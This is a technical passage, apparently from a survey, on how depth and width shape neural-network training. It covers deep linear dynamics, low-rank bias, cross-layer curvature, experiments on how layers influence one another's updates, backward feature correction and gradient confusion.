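The same multiplication can make a network learn faster. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, asked what happens when one weight matrix is replaced by a product of several. The network can represent exactly the same functions as before, so any change in speed must come from training. For a balanced network with one output, they showed that a small step of gradient descent changes the product $W$ by

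$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\|W\|^{2-2/L}\left(g + (L-1)\,g_W\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient in the one-layer model and $g_W$ is the part of it that points along $W$. The step grows as $W$ moves away from zero, and it favours the direction in which $W$ has already moved, much as momentum does. They also proved that no penalty added to the loss of the one-layer model could produce the same effect.

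For example, suppose two weights have to reach targets of 10 and 1, and the loss is the fourth power of each error divided by four. A gradient step multiplies an error $\Delta$ by $1 - \eta\Delta^2$. The large error limits the learning rate to 0.02. At that rate, the small error shrinks by only 2 per cent in the first step and by less in every later one. In a two-layer network, the length of $W$ multiplies the step, so once the first weight is close to 10, the second moves about ten times as fast. With a squared-error loss, a step shrinks large and small errors by the same factor, so there is no such gain.

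The experimental results matched this. On the task of predicting ethanol concentration from 128 sensor readings, with the learning rate tuned separately for each depth, networks of two and three layers trained slightly more slowly than one layer under squared error but much faster under the fourth-power loss. Hidden layers of 1 unit and of 100 units gave similar curves, as expected, because the equation does not include width. The three-layer network trained faster than a single layer using the optimisers AdaGrad or AdaDelta, but a single layer using Adam was considerably faster than the three-layer network.

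When the weights start near zero, adding a few layers is enough to stall training on the plateau. A four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer network was still stuck after 100,000. When each layer instead started close to the identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, both networks began learning immediately and learned faster than a one-layer network.

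Arora, Cohen and Hazan also split each fully connected layer of a small convolutional MNIST network into two matrices. This increased the parameter count by about 15 per cent, and the training loss fell considerably faster under every setting they tried. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) therefore presents inserting linear layers as a practical way to speed up the training of nonlinear networks. But the evidence covers only training loss on small tasks, and the squared-error result shows that the speedup is not general.

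### Incremental learning and the starting weights

Learning is incremental if a network nearly finishes one pattern before it starts the next. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) defines this with two thresholds. For example, the stronger pattern must reach 90 per cent of its final strength before the weaker one reaches 10 per cent. For these thresholds and a stronger pattern of strength 1, the equation gives the following upper limits on the starting strength.

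| Ratio of the two strengths | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| 1.1 | $3 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.00008 |

For two patterns of similar strength, a two-layer network would have to start with individual weights below about $10^{-10}$, which no one would use in practice. With three layers, weights of 0.04 are enough. Gissin and colleagues proved that as the patterns' strengths approach each other, the required starting strength shrinks exponentially in two-layer networks but only polynomially in deeper ones. The important change is therefore between two layers and three, and both networks in the running pair have far more than three layers.

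### The preference for low-rank solutions

The order of learning can determine which solution a network finds. When many solutions fit the training data, a network that learns one pattern at a time may fit all the data before the weaker patterns have grown. The solution then has low rank, meaning it uses few patterns.

Arora, Hu and colleagues tested this on matrix completion in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They generated 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, trained the network on a random selection of entries and measured its error on the rest. The network was a product of two, three or four full-sized matrices, so it could represent any 100-by-100 matrix at every depth. When trained on few entries, products of three and four matrices recovered the remaining entries much better than a product of two. When trained on many entries, all three did well.

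The added layers did not let the network represent any new functions, so this difference came from training. Effective rank, which counts patterns but gives little weight to very weak ones, was lower with three matrices than with two, and four gave almost the same results as three. Smaller starting weights also lowered the effective rank with two matrices. Arora, Hu and colleagues thought two matrices might eventually match three, but only with starting weights far below the usual size.

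The effect also depends on the kind of task. Earlier work found that when a linear network with one output is trained to separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the same solution at every depth, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to nonlinear networks. It proposed that deeper networks favour low-rank solutions because a larger share of their possible weight settings produces such functions. This explanation does not depend on the order in which a network learns things, and the paper reported the preference both before and after training. Adding linear layers to nonlinear networks did not enlarge the set of functions they could represent, but it improved their results on new images from CIFAR and ImageNet.

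Lower rank is not always better. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), which shares only its main title with the paper by Gissin and colleagues, put fully connected ReLU layers on top of a 20-layer residual network and trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding more of these layers lowered the effective rank of the average class scores, and widening them generally raised it. Lower rank usually went with worse results on new images, probably because the scores separated the classes by smaller margins. This need not contradict the matrix experiments, where the true answer had low rank and the missing patterns were therefore mostly errors. A classifier with ten classes needs enough patterns to tell them all apart, and losing one of those reduces accuracy.

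Training settings can also lower the rank. In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues found that small batches, high learning rates and strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) push weight matrices towards low rank. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) showed that in linear networks with weight decay, the randomness of small batches can make training jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one.

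Weight decay confounds comparisons of depth. In the equation of Arora, Cohen and Hazan, a decay coefficient $\lambda$ shrinks the product of $L$ layers by a fraction $\eta\lambda L$ per step. At the same learning rate $\eta$ and coefficient, the product therefore decays four times as fast in a plain 36-layer linear network as in a 9-layer one, and this alone could cause a difference in rank between the two.

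The results so far make different demands on the starting weights:

| Result | What it needs at the start |
|---|---|
| The equation for $a$ | Balanced layers that do not mix patterns; the weights can be large |
| Long plateaus | Small weights in two or more layers |
| Incremental learning | A small product, and an extremely small one with only two layers |
| Better completion of low-rank matrices | Weights near zero |
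| Faster training under the fourth-power loss | Balanced layers, close to the identity if there are many |
| Low rank through weight decay and small batches | No special starting size |

Networks with ordinary starting weights may therefore have learning curves with little of the staircase shape. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that a wide enough network can start closer to a solution than to the plateau. In that case it trains lazily, meaning its weights change little.

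### Random starting weights and finite width

Width has no effect on speed in the equation for $a$, but this follows from the tidy starting weights. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) drops the assumptions of balanced layers and uncorrelated training inputs. Its theory predicts the average loss curve of a deep linear network with ordinary random weights, trained on random data, when the width, number of inputs and number of examples are all large and in fixed proportion.

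In this setting, a narrow network learns more slowly because the noise from its random starting weights is stronger. Wider networks therefore had lower losses throughout training under μP. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, they could learn more slowly because their features changed less in each step.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also studied data in which a few input directions vary a great deal and most vary little, as in many natural datasets. A number $\beta$ describes how easy the task is, and under lazy training the loss falls as $t^{-\beta}$. For hard tasks, with $\beta$ below 1, very wide networks that learn features do better:

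$$\text{loss} \propto t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

For $\beta = 0.5$, reducing the loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps under lazy training and about 32 times as many with feature learning. Adding hidden layers beyond the first did not change the exponent. Networks of limited width followed the feature-learning curve at first and then fell behind it.

In the running example, this theory suggests that the 9-layer network has an advantage because it is twice as wide and has fewer layers in which noise can build up. The theory does not predict how large the advantage would be in a transformer, and because its model is linear, it leaves out whatever the deeper network's 27 extra layers could compute.

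### Separating training from expressive power

Unlike an ordinary layer, a linear layer added directly before or after an existing weight matrix changes how a network trains without changing the functions it can represent. This holds as long as the new layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the matrix's input and output. Multiplying the two matrices after training gives a network of the original size. Golubeva and colleagues rejected factorised matrices as a control for width because factorising changes how the network trains.

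One could investigate why the 36-layer network leads by splitting some matrices in the 9-layer network into products, retuning the learning rate and training on the same data. If the loss moved a good part of the way towards that of the deeper network, multiplication between layers would be a plausible reason for the lead. If it didn't, the extra nonlinear steps would be the more likely reason. The split network can represent the same functions as the original 9-layer network but has more weights during training, so the two would not have equal parameter counts.

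Activation functions break the theory in several places. The patterns no longer develop independently, because the effect of a layer depends on the input. Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to hold early in training, while tanh units still respond almost linearly, and to fail after that. The balance between layers also becomes approximate. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived an exact formula for how fast the difference between the squared sizes of two neighbouring layers changes. For an activation function $\sigma$, the change depends on

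$$z\,\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z)$$

This is zero for linear units and ReLUs, so those networks keep the difference constant if the steps are very small. For tanh, it is about −0.0007 at $z = 0.1$ and −0.34 at $z = 1$, so tanh networks become less balanced as the signals grow.

That is enough to predict the first plateau in a nonlinear network with smooth activation functions and one output. Suppose the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others with weights of ordinary size. The time to leave the plateau hardly depends on $\varepsilon$ when $r$ is 1, grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when $r$ is 2, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ when $r$ is 3 or more. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles this time when $r$ is 2, and multiplies it by 10 when $r$ is 3 and by 100 when $r$ is 4. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor,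 so a 36-layer network need not have a longer plateau than a 9-layer one, as long as its extra layers start with weights of ordinary size.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They set the constant from a single MNIST run for each number of small layers, then closely predicted the waiting times for other starting sizes and for CIFAR-10. The wait was inversely proportional to the overall correlation between inputs and targets, so the network still learned stronger signals sooner.

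The staircase carried over only partly. When the target contained several nonlinear features, they all began to grow together, in proportions fixed by the data, rather than each producing a separate drop in the loss. This does not contradict the earlier theory, because a linear network with one output has only one pattern to learn. But it means that a single drop in a nonlinear network's loss can't be read as the learning of a single feature. The analysis also stops soon after the first drop and requires some linear correlation between inputs and target. For later stages of training, and for networks with several outputs, the influence of one layer on another has to be measured directly.

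## Measuring how layers influence one another's updates

One layer influences another's learning if a small change in its weights alters the other layer's next gradient. This differs from influence in computing the network's answer. In a plain network, layer 2 affects the calculation in layer 5 only through layers 3 and 4. In training, both layers get their gradients from the same output error, so a change in layer 2 can alter layer 5's next update while the weights of layers 3 and 4 stay fixed. Skipping a layer in a trained network and recording how the answers change measures that layer's influence in computing the answer, but not how it affected the training of other layers.

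### How a change in one layer reaches another's gradient

In a network with two weights, $y = w_1 w_2$, a target of 1 and a loss of $(1-y)^2/2$, the gradient for $w_1$ is $-(1-y)\,w_2$. Raising $w_2$ changes both factors of this gradient, the remaining error $1-y$ and the sensitivity of the output to $w_1$, which is $w_2$.

With both weights at 0.5, raising $w_2$ by 0.01 adds 0.0025 to the gradient for $w_1$ through the smaller error and subtracts 0.0075 through the larger sensitivity. The gradient becomes more negative, so the next step raises $w_1$ further than it otherwise would. The two weights therefore speed each other up early in training. With both weights at 1, the output already matches the target, so the same change adds 0.01 through the error and nothing through the sensitivity. The next step then lowers $w_1$, so late in training each weight corrects for changes in the other.

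For whole layers, let $q(x)$ be the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs for example $x$, let $H(x)$ describe how those slopes change when the outputs change, and let $J_j(x)$ be the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights in layer $j$. Averaged over $m$ examples, a small change $\Delta W_i$ in layer $i$ changes the gradient of layer $j$ by

$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_j}\right) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_x \Big[\, J_j^\top H J_i\,\Delta W_i + (\Delta J_j)^\top q \,\Big]$$

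The first term is the effect through the error. The average of $J_j^\top H J_i$ is the Gauss-Newton block that links the two layers, and it is large when the layers move the outputs in similar ways. As Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter*, for a squared-error loss this block is the overlap of the two layers' sensitivities. The second term is the direct change in the sensitivity of layer $j$, which shrinks to zero as the errors do. The two terms make up the cross-layer curvature, the part of the loss curvature that links weights in different layers.

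### Pushing one layer and watching the others

In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) measured this influence in fully connected ReLU networks with five layers of weights, 256 units per hidden layer and about 284,000 weights. The networks were trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Training used 40 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. On this task, networks usually fit the training pairs early and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking, so their weights keep changing over a long run.

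Lee trained 512 networks with AdamW and 512 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent that adds random noise to every step. At many points during training, Lee copied a network, perturbed one layer of the copy, and then trained both networks under identical conditions, so that any later difference between them came from the perturbation.

The push changed the layer's stable rank. A weight matrix is a sum of patterns, each of which links one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output with some strength $\sigma_k$. The stable rank is

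$$r = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest strength. A matrix with strengths 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.5. Over 32 steps, the push moved the weights in the direction that raises this number fastest, by about a tenth of the layer's size. The response of another layer is the change in its own stable rank as a fraction of the change in the pushed layer. Lee combined the responses in the two directions into one number for each pair of layers, their geometric mean.

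The analysis left out layer 1, whose input is the data. The other four layers form three pairs of neighbours, two pairs that are two layers apart and one pair that is three layers apart. Lee calls it the full order when neighbours respond most on average, layers two apart less and layers three apart least. The table gives the share of networks with this order, for pushes up to step 15,000 (early) and from step 60,000 (late).

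| Time of measurement | AdamW, early | AdamW, late | SGLD, early | SGLD, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 511 steps after the first push | 30.3% | 99.6% | 26.1% | 92.1% |
| One step after the first push | 23.2% | 97.5% | 39.3% | 82.4% |

If the six possible orders were equally likely, 17 per cent of networks would show this one by chance. The order also appeared with pushes a tenth as strong, but after 511 steps only 75 per cent of SGLD networks showed it, because the noise hid such a small push.

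These percentages measure how consistent the order is, not how strongly influence falls with distance. The responses of individual pairs, pooled over the late pushes and measured after 511 steps, give a better idea of how strongly it falls.

| Pair of layers | Distance | AdamW | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 6.93% | 1.14% |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6.93% | 2.30% |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 3.10% | 1.08% |
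| 2 and 4 | 2 | 6.42% | 1.24% |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 2.89% | 0.87% |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 2.65% | 0.50% |

In the AdamW networks, layers 2 and 4 respond to each other twice as strongly as layers 4 and 5, which are adjacent. The response is weak in every pair that includes layer 5, and the only pair three layers apart is one of them, so layer 5 accounts for part of the fall in response with distance. Among the pairs that include layer 5, the AdamW response falls only from 3.10 to 2.65 per cent as the distance grows.

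Lee corrected for this with a ratio in which each layer appears once above the line and once below, where $\chi_{ij}$ is the response of layers $i$ and $j$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\chi_{24}\,\chi_{35}}{\chi_{23}\,\chi_{45}}}$$

If each layer's overall strength multiplies the response, it cancels out of the ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that neighbouring layers respond more than layers two apart. The median ratio was 0.93 for AdamW and 0.94 for SGLD, so layers two apart responded 6 or 7 per cent less. The ratio was below 1 in 99.4 per cent of the AdamW networks but only 72.7 per cent of the SGLD networks; chance would give about half. The difference is therefore small but very consistent under AdamW, and much less certain under SGLD.

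The SGLD figure of 92.1 per cent after 511 steps also comes from fewer networks, 165 of the 512, while the one-step figure of 82.4 per cent includes all of them. The networks' training accuracy collapsed every 1,700 to 3,000 steps, usually just after the sharpness had passed its stability limit, and Lee discarded the runs that included a collapse.

### Alignment and the product rule

Lee calculated both terms of the gradient change to find out how the push affects the other layers. The sensitivity term was about 2 per cent as large as the error term in the AdamW networks and 5 to 16 per cent as large in the SGLD networks. A push therefore affects other layers mainly by changing the outputs, which changes the error. The layers that respond most are those that change the outputs in the same way as the pushed layer.

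Neighbouring layers do this when they are aligned, meaning that the strongest output pattern of one is the strongest input pattern of the next. If the ReLU passes this shared pattern unchanged, the signal along it is

$$a(x)\;\sigma_1(W_i)\;\sigma_1(W_{i+1})$$

Here $a(x)$ measures how strongly the input to layer $i$ contains that layer's strongest input pattern. Raising either layer's $\sigma_1$ by 1 per cent raises the signal by 1 per cent for every example, so both changes affect the outputs in the same proportions across examples.

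In the AdamW networks, the alignment between neighbouring layers rose from about 0.4 at step 10,000 to nearly 1 by step 50,000, on a scale where unrelated patterns score about 0.05 and identical ones score 1. At step 20,000, when the networks differed most, those with better alignment also had stronger responses (correlation 0.80). In the SGLD networks, alignment reached 0.40 between layers 3 and 4 and 0.28 between layers 4 and 5, but stayed at 0.04 between layers 2 and 3. Yet after 511 steps, layers 2 and 3 responded to each other slightly more than layers 4 and 5 did, so alignment does not predict how strongly every pair responds.

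For SGLD, Lee traced the alignment to weight decay, which steadily removes the imbalance between neighbouring layers that a linear network would keep. Units that are active on only some examples restore the imbalance. In the SGLD networks, layers 2 and 3 did not align because much of layer 2's strongest output pattern ran through units that were often off. The AdamW networks had strong weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent per step. Language models usually train with much less weight decay, so alignment may be weaker in them.

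Alignment also suggests a rule for how similarly distant layers move the outputs. The similarity is measured by a cosine, which is 0 for unrelated changes and 1 for proportional ones. If two layers are connected only through the layers between them, their cosine is the product of the cosines of the neighbouring pairs along the way. For layers 2 and 5 of the AdamW networks, this product was 0.76 and the measured cosine was 0.77. In the SGLD networks, the cosine fell more slowly with distance than the rule predicts.

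Neighbouring layers in the AdamW networks had an average cosine of 0.91. If the product rule held with this value in plain networks as deep as the two in the running example, the cosine between the first and last layers would be $0.91^8 \approx 0.47$ with 9 layers and $0.91^{35} \approx 0.04$ with 36, so the ends of the deeper network would hardly influence each other. Transformers may not follow this rule, because their residual connections link distant layers directly.

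The preference for neighbours doesn't show that a network has learned the general rule. Of the 512 AdamW networks, 14 answered every training question correctly but never exceeded 3 per cent accuracy on new questions. All 14 still showed the full order late in training, with an average alignment of 0.98.

All 1,024 networks had the same shape, so the experiment can't show how depth or width changes influence. They also had no residual connections or normalisation. Four layers are too few to be certain that influence keeps falling beyond a distance of two.

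### Cross-layer curvature at different depths and widths

Hong and colleagues varied both dimensions while studying influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one removed some of its training examples. The calculation needs the curvature of the loss, and many methods simplify it by ignoring the blocks that link different layers. To see how much these methods leave out, Hong and colleagues measured

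$$\rho = \frac{\|G - B\|}{\|G\|}$$

where $G$ is the whole Gauss-Newton matrix, $B$ keeps only the blocks within layers, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 0.5 means that the cross-layer blocks contain a quarter of the total squared curvature.

The experiments used small tanh networks that classified 8-by-8 images of digits. Cross-layer curvature rose strongly as the number of hidden layers increased from 1 to 4 to 8, but only slightly as the width of a single hidden layer increased from 32 to 128 units. The curvature fell slightly during training.

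Part of the rise with depth follows from counting. Suppose a network has $K$ layers of weights, all blocks within layers are equally large, and every cross-layer block is $c$ times that size. Then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)c^2}{1+(K-1)c^2}}$$

For $c = 0.5$, $\rho$ is 0.45 with two layers of weights and 0.82 with nine, although the link between any two layers is equally strong in both networks. A higher $\rho$ therefore does not show that each pair interacts more strongly. The total interaction still matters, because a training step changes all the layers at once and the effects of all the pairs add up. The 36-layer network has 630 pairs of layers, and the 9-layer network has 36.

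The comparison wasn't matched for parameter count either. Judging by the sizes of their weight matrices, the networks grew from about 1,200 to 3,000 weights in the depth series and from about 2,400 to 9,500 in the width series. Parameter count alone probably doesn't explain the effect of depth, since it grew more in the width series, where the curvature changed less. However, all the networks had the same learning rate, and the overlap between the two series complicates the comparison. With one hidden layer, ignoring the cross-layer blocks caused 7 per cent of the total approximation error at a width of 16 and about 20 per cent at widths of 32, 64 and 128. Width may therefore matter more in very narrow networks than the width series suggests.

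Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, use a measure that does not grow merely because there are more pairs. For layers $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\frac{\|H_{ij}\|}{\sqrt{\|H_{ii}\|\,\|H_{jj}\|}}$$

where the blocks $H_{ij}$ describe the curvature of the loss with respect to the layers' activations instead of their weights. In plain 12-layer networks of width 64, trained on CIFAR-10, this coupling fell steadily with distance, to 0.24 for the most distant layers, before training had even begun. Residual networks kept a higher coupling between distant layers, but they also lacked the normalisation of the plain ones, so the difference may not come from the residual connections.

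Lee found no stable order by distance early in training, while Bolshim and Kugaevskikh found one at the start. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. A plain network computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before, so the activations of neighbouring layers are related from the start. Lee's push acts on the strongest patterns in the weights, which are random and unrelated at the start. When Lee repeated the calculation with random patterns in trained networks, the cosine between any two layers was close to zero.

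Bolshim and Kugaevskikh also narrowed one layer in the middle of a six-layer network. After training, the coupling between the layers on either side was 0.88 when the middle layer had 512 units, 0.84 with 128 and 0.37 with 4. As in the digit results, a very narrow layer weakens the links between other layers, but beyond a moderate width, extra units change little. Both networks in the running pair are far wider than that, so any difference in how their layers influence one another is more likely to come from depth.

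Language models may have weaker cross-layer curvature than these small classifiers because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Hong and colleagues cite a theory in which the curvature blocks that link different groups of weights become negligible, relative to those within a group, as the number of possible outputs grows. But the theory covers only random starting weights and networks with at most one hidden layer, and cross-layer curvature grew in the measurements on digits as layers were added.

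### Weights that share paths

A ReLU network without biases can also be written as a sum over paths. A path starts at one input and runs through one unit in each layer to the output. For a network with one output,

$$f(x) = \sum_{p} x_p\,A_p \prod_{k=1}^{L} w_p^{(k)}$$

where $x_p$ is the input at the start of path $p$, $w_p^{(k)}$ is the weight it uses in layer $k$, and $A_p$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Each path is a chain of multiplied weights, so the gradient of a weight is a sum over all the active paths through it. Two weights affect each other's sensitivity only if some active path runs through both.

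de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, used this description to compare pairs of weights. Two weights in adjacent layers that meet at a unit fix three units of any path they share. Two weights in layers further apart fix four. If every layer has $n$ units, the adjacent pair therefore shares $n$ times as many paths, and the theory finds a coupling that is $n$ times as strong.

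Summed over a whole layer, a weight's coupling to the next layer is no stronger than its coupling to the layer after that. The weight shares paths with only $n$ weights in the next layer but with all $n^2$ weights in the one after, and the smaller number of partners cancels the stronger coupling to each. This is consistent with Lee, who did not find a strong preference for neighbouring layers from the start. The path theory therefore explains how individual weights come to depend on each other, but a preference between whole layers needs an additional cause, such as alignment.

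The theory predicts that strongly connected units in successive layers join into channels during training. If a unit has slightly larger incoming weights than its neighbours, its outgoing weights grow faster, which in turn makes the incoming ones grow faster. De Jong and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of four datasets, mostly with ten hidden layers of about ten units. After training, they removed weights of below-average size and followed the remaining connections backward from the output. They reached fewer units than in untrained networks, as the theory predicts.

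Channels formed only when the starting weights were small. Some networks with larger starting weights still reached high accuracy without them, so channels are not necessary for learning. The networks had about as many layers as units per layer, whereas a language model is much wider than it is deep.

### Later layers that change what earlier layers learn

Later layers also influence earlier ones. As the later layers learn, they change the error signal that reaches the earlier layers, which may then learn features they would not have learned if trained alone. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li called this backward feature correction. It may give depth an advantage unrelated to speed.

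For example, suppose the label is a product, $y = ZS$, of two independent features that each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. The lower layer has to learn $S$, but $S$ alone is uncorrelated with the label because $Z$ flips the sign half of the time. Once the upper layers have learned $Z$, the error signal they send down contains $Z$ as a factor. Multiplying the label by $Z$ gives $Z^2 S = S$, so the lower layer can now detect $S$.

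Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, turned this idea into a theory and an algorithm. The original Neural LoFi (low-degree filtering) trains a network one layer at a time, from the input upward. Each layer picks out the directions in its input that best predict the labels and passes them on through random weights. The new version, BackLoFi, then adds a pass from top to bottom that uses the sensitivity of the upper layers to correct the features below.

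The correction rests on a theorem about the two sets of weights that belong to a hidden unit. Let $p$ be how strongly the unit's incoming weights detect a certain lower feature, and $r$ how strongly its outgoing weights drive a certain response in the layer above. If the starting weights are small, the activation function is smooth and the surrounding layers stay fixed, then early in training

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx k\,r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} \approx k\,p$$

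The rate $k$ is proportional to how strongly the feature and the response together predict the label. The sum $p + r$ grows as $e^{kt}$ and the difference $p - r$ shrinks as $e^{-kt}$. If $p$ starts at 0.02 and $r$ at 0, both are about 0.20 when $kt = 3$. The feature and the response therefore grow as a pair, and the fastest-growing pairs soon dominate.

The theorem also offers another explanation for alignment. The growing part of $p$ and $r$ differs from unit to unit, but for each unit it is the same in the incoming and outgoing weights. The lower layer's strongest output pattern therefore becomes the upper layer's strongest input pattern, even without weight decay. Lee's networks used ReLUs and started from weights of ordinary size, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions, and weight decay remains the better supported explanation for their alignment.

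Dandi and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial data with visible features and hidden ones that become detectable only through a signal from above, as in the example. Training layer by layer recovered only the visible features, while BackLoFi and ordinary joint training recovered both. For inputs of $d$ numbers, the theory predicts that learning the visible features takes about $d^{2.5}$ examples and learning the hidden ones about $d^3$. With 100 inputs, that would be roughly 100,000 and one million.

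They then trained fully connected and convolutional networks to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. At equal width, BackLoFi had a lower test error than the forward-only version at every training set size. With the convolutional network, BackLoFi trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of the forward-only version trained on 50,000. With 500 images, it was two points better than gradient descent. Gradient descent was clearly better on the largest training sets, where BackLoFi closed only about half of the gap between layer-by-layer and joint training. They chose each method's settings by its test error, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

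These results are good evidence that later layers help earlier ones find features in real images. They don't show that the benefit grows with depth, because the experiments compared training methods on the same architecture rather than networks of different shapes.

### Repeating the push on two matched shapes

The missing experiment would measure how layers influence one another's updates in two networks with equal parameter counts. A small version of the running pair would be enough, with one transformer of 36 layers and width 128 and another of 9 layers and width 256. Each has 7.1 million weights, excluding embeddings. This smaller pair keeps the original depths and the eightfold difference in depth-to-width ratio.

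1. Tune the learning rate for each shape and train both with three seeds. Save checkpoints at the same numbers of tokens and also at the same values of the loss, because influence changes as the loss falls.
2. At each checkpoint, take each layer's most recent update as its push direction $d_i$. This is the change that training itself makes, so it shows the influence that matters in practice. Repeat the measurement with a push along the layer's strongest patterns, as in Lee's experiment.
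3. Calculate $M_{ij} = d_i^\top G_{ij}\, d_j$ for every pair of layers, where $G_{ij}$ is their Gauss-Newton block. The normalised value $M_{ij}/\sqrt{M_{ii}M_{jj}}$ is the cosine that measures how similarly the two updates move the outputs.
4. Do the same with the full curvature. Subtracting the Gauss-Newton part leaves the direct change in sensitivity.
5. Check a few layers with real pushes. Copy the network, move one layer by 1 per cent of its size, and train the copy and the original on the same batches for 512 steps. A copy without a push shows how much of the difference is numerical noise.
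6. Plot influence against the number of layers between the pair, and again against that number as a fraction of the total depth. Neighbours in the 9-layer network are as far apart, as a fraction of depth, as layers four apart in the 36-layer one.

The calculation needs only products of the curvature matrix with individual directions, so it can avoid storing the full matrix, which would have about $5 \times 10^{13}$ entries for each of these networks. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh describe the standard way to compute each product, which is to differentiate the gradient along that direction. Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary training steps and gives one layer's influence on all the others, so 36 products cover the deep network and 9 cover the wide one.

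The change in shape could affect both the influence profiles and the loss, so a difference between the two profiles would not be enough to explain a difference in loss. The case that influence affects loss would be stronger if the profiles differed more between shapes than between seeds, and if they separated before the loss curves did. The best evidence would come from changing the influence while keeping the shape fixed.

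One way to measure how layers influence one another's updates is to update them in groups instead of all at once, recalculating the gradients after each group so that they reflect the latest changes to the other layers. If this helps the 36-layer network much more than the 9-layer one, and the gap between their losses after the same number of passes over the layers changes accordingly, interference between simultaneous updates accounts for part of the effect of shape. The extra gradient calculations require more compute, so the comparison should hold the number of complete passes equal and report compute separately.

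To test for backward feature correction, one could train the lower half of each network first, with a temporary output layer, then freeze it and train the upper half. The increase in loss compared with joint training measures how much the lower layers gain from training with the upper ones. Suppose that under joint training, the 36-layer network's loss is 0.03 nats lower than the 9-layer network's. If the gap disappears when both networks are trained in halves, backward feature correction probably explains it. If the gap stays at 0.03 nats, the correction helps both networks equally and can't explain the gap.

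## Measuring conflict between the gradients of different examples

A network uses the same weights for every example, so a training step that lowers the loss on one example also changes the loss on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, uses the term negative interference for when training on one example worsens performance on others. If this happens more often in deep, narrow networks than in shallow, wide ones, it could slow the training of the deep, narrow networks even when signals and gradients reach every layer.

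### A step on one of two examples

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$, with one entry for each weight. A small step of gradient descent on example $i$ changes the loss on example $j$ by

$$\Delta C_j \approx -\eta\; g_i \cdot g_j$$

where the inner product $g_i \cdot g_j$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the loss on $j$ rises.

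Suppose a model has two weights, both zero, and computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The loss is half the squared error. Example A has the input (2, 1) and a target of 1, which gives the gradient (−2, −1). Example B has the input (1, 2). Its gradient is (−1, −2) if its target is 1, and (1, 2) if its target is −1. The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | B's target is 1 | B's target is −1 |
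|---|---|---|
| Inner product of the gradients | 4 | −4 |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Loss on A after a step on A | 0.5 → 0.125 | 0.5 → 0.125 |
| Loss on B after a step on A | 0.5 → 0.18 | 0.5 → 0.98 |
| Each loss after a step on the average gradient instead | 0.5 → 0.15 | 0.5 → 0.45 |

When the gradients conflict, the step on A raises the total loss from 1 to 1.105. Averaging the two gradients prevents this, but each loss then falls by only 0.05, compared with 0.35 when the gradients agree. The weights (1, −1) fit both examples perfectly, so the examples are compatible despite the conflict. The tangent kernel entry for A and B is 4 in both cases, so the conflict comes from the opposite signs of the errors.

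Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, define gradient confusion as a bound on the worst such conflict. It is the smallest number $\zeta \ge 0$ for which

$$g_i \cdot g_j \ge -\zeta \quad \text{for every pair } i \ne j$$

In the example, $\zeta$ is 0 when the gradients agree and 4 when they conflict. The experiments instead use the cosine between gradients, which doesn't shrink just because the gradients get smaller. For losses that are steep wherever they are far above their minimum, the paper proves that gradient descent on single examples lowers the loss quickly until the loss reaches a floor proportional to $\zeta$. Confusion should therefore matter most late in training.

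### Gradient confusion at different depths and widths

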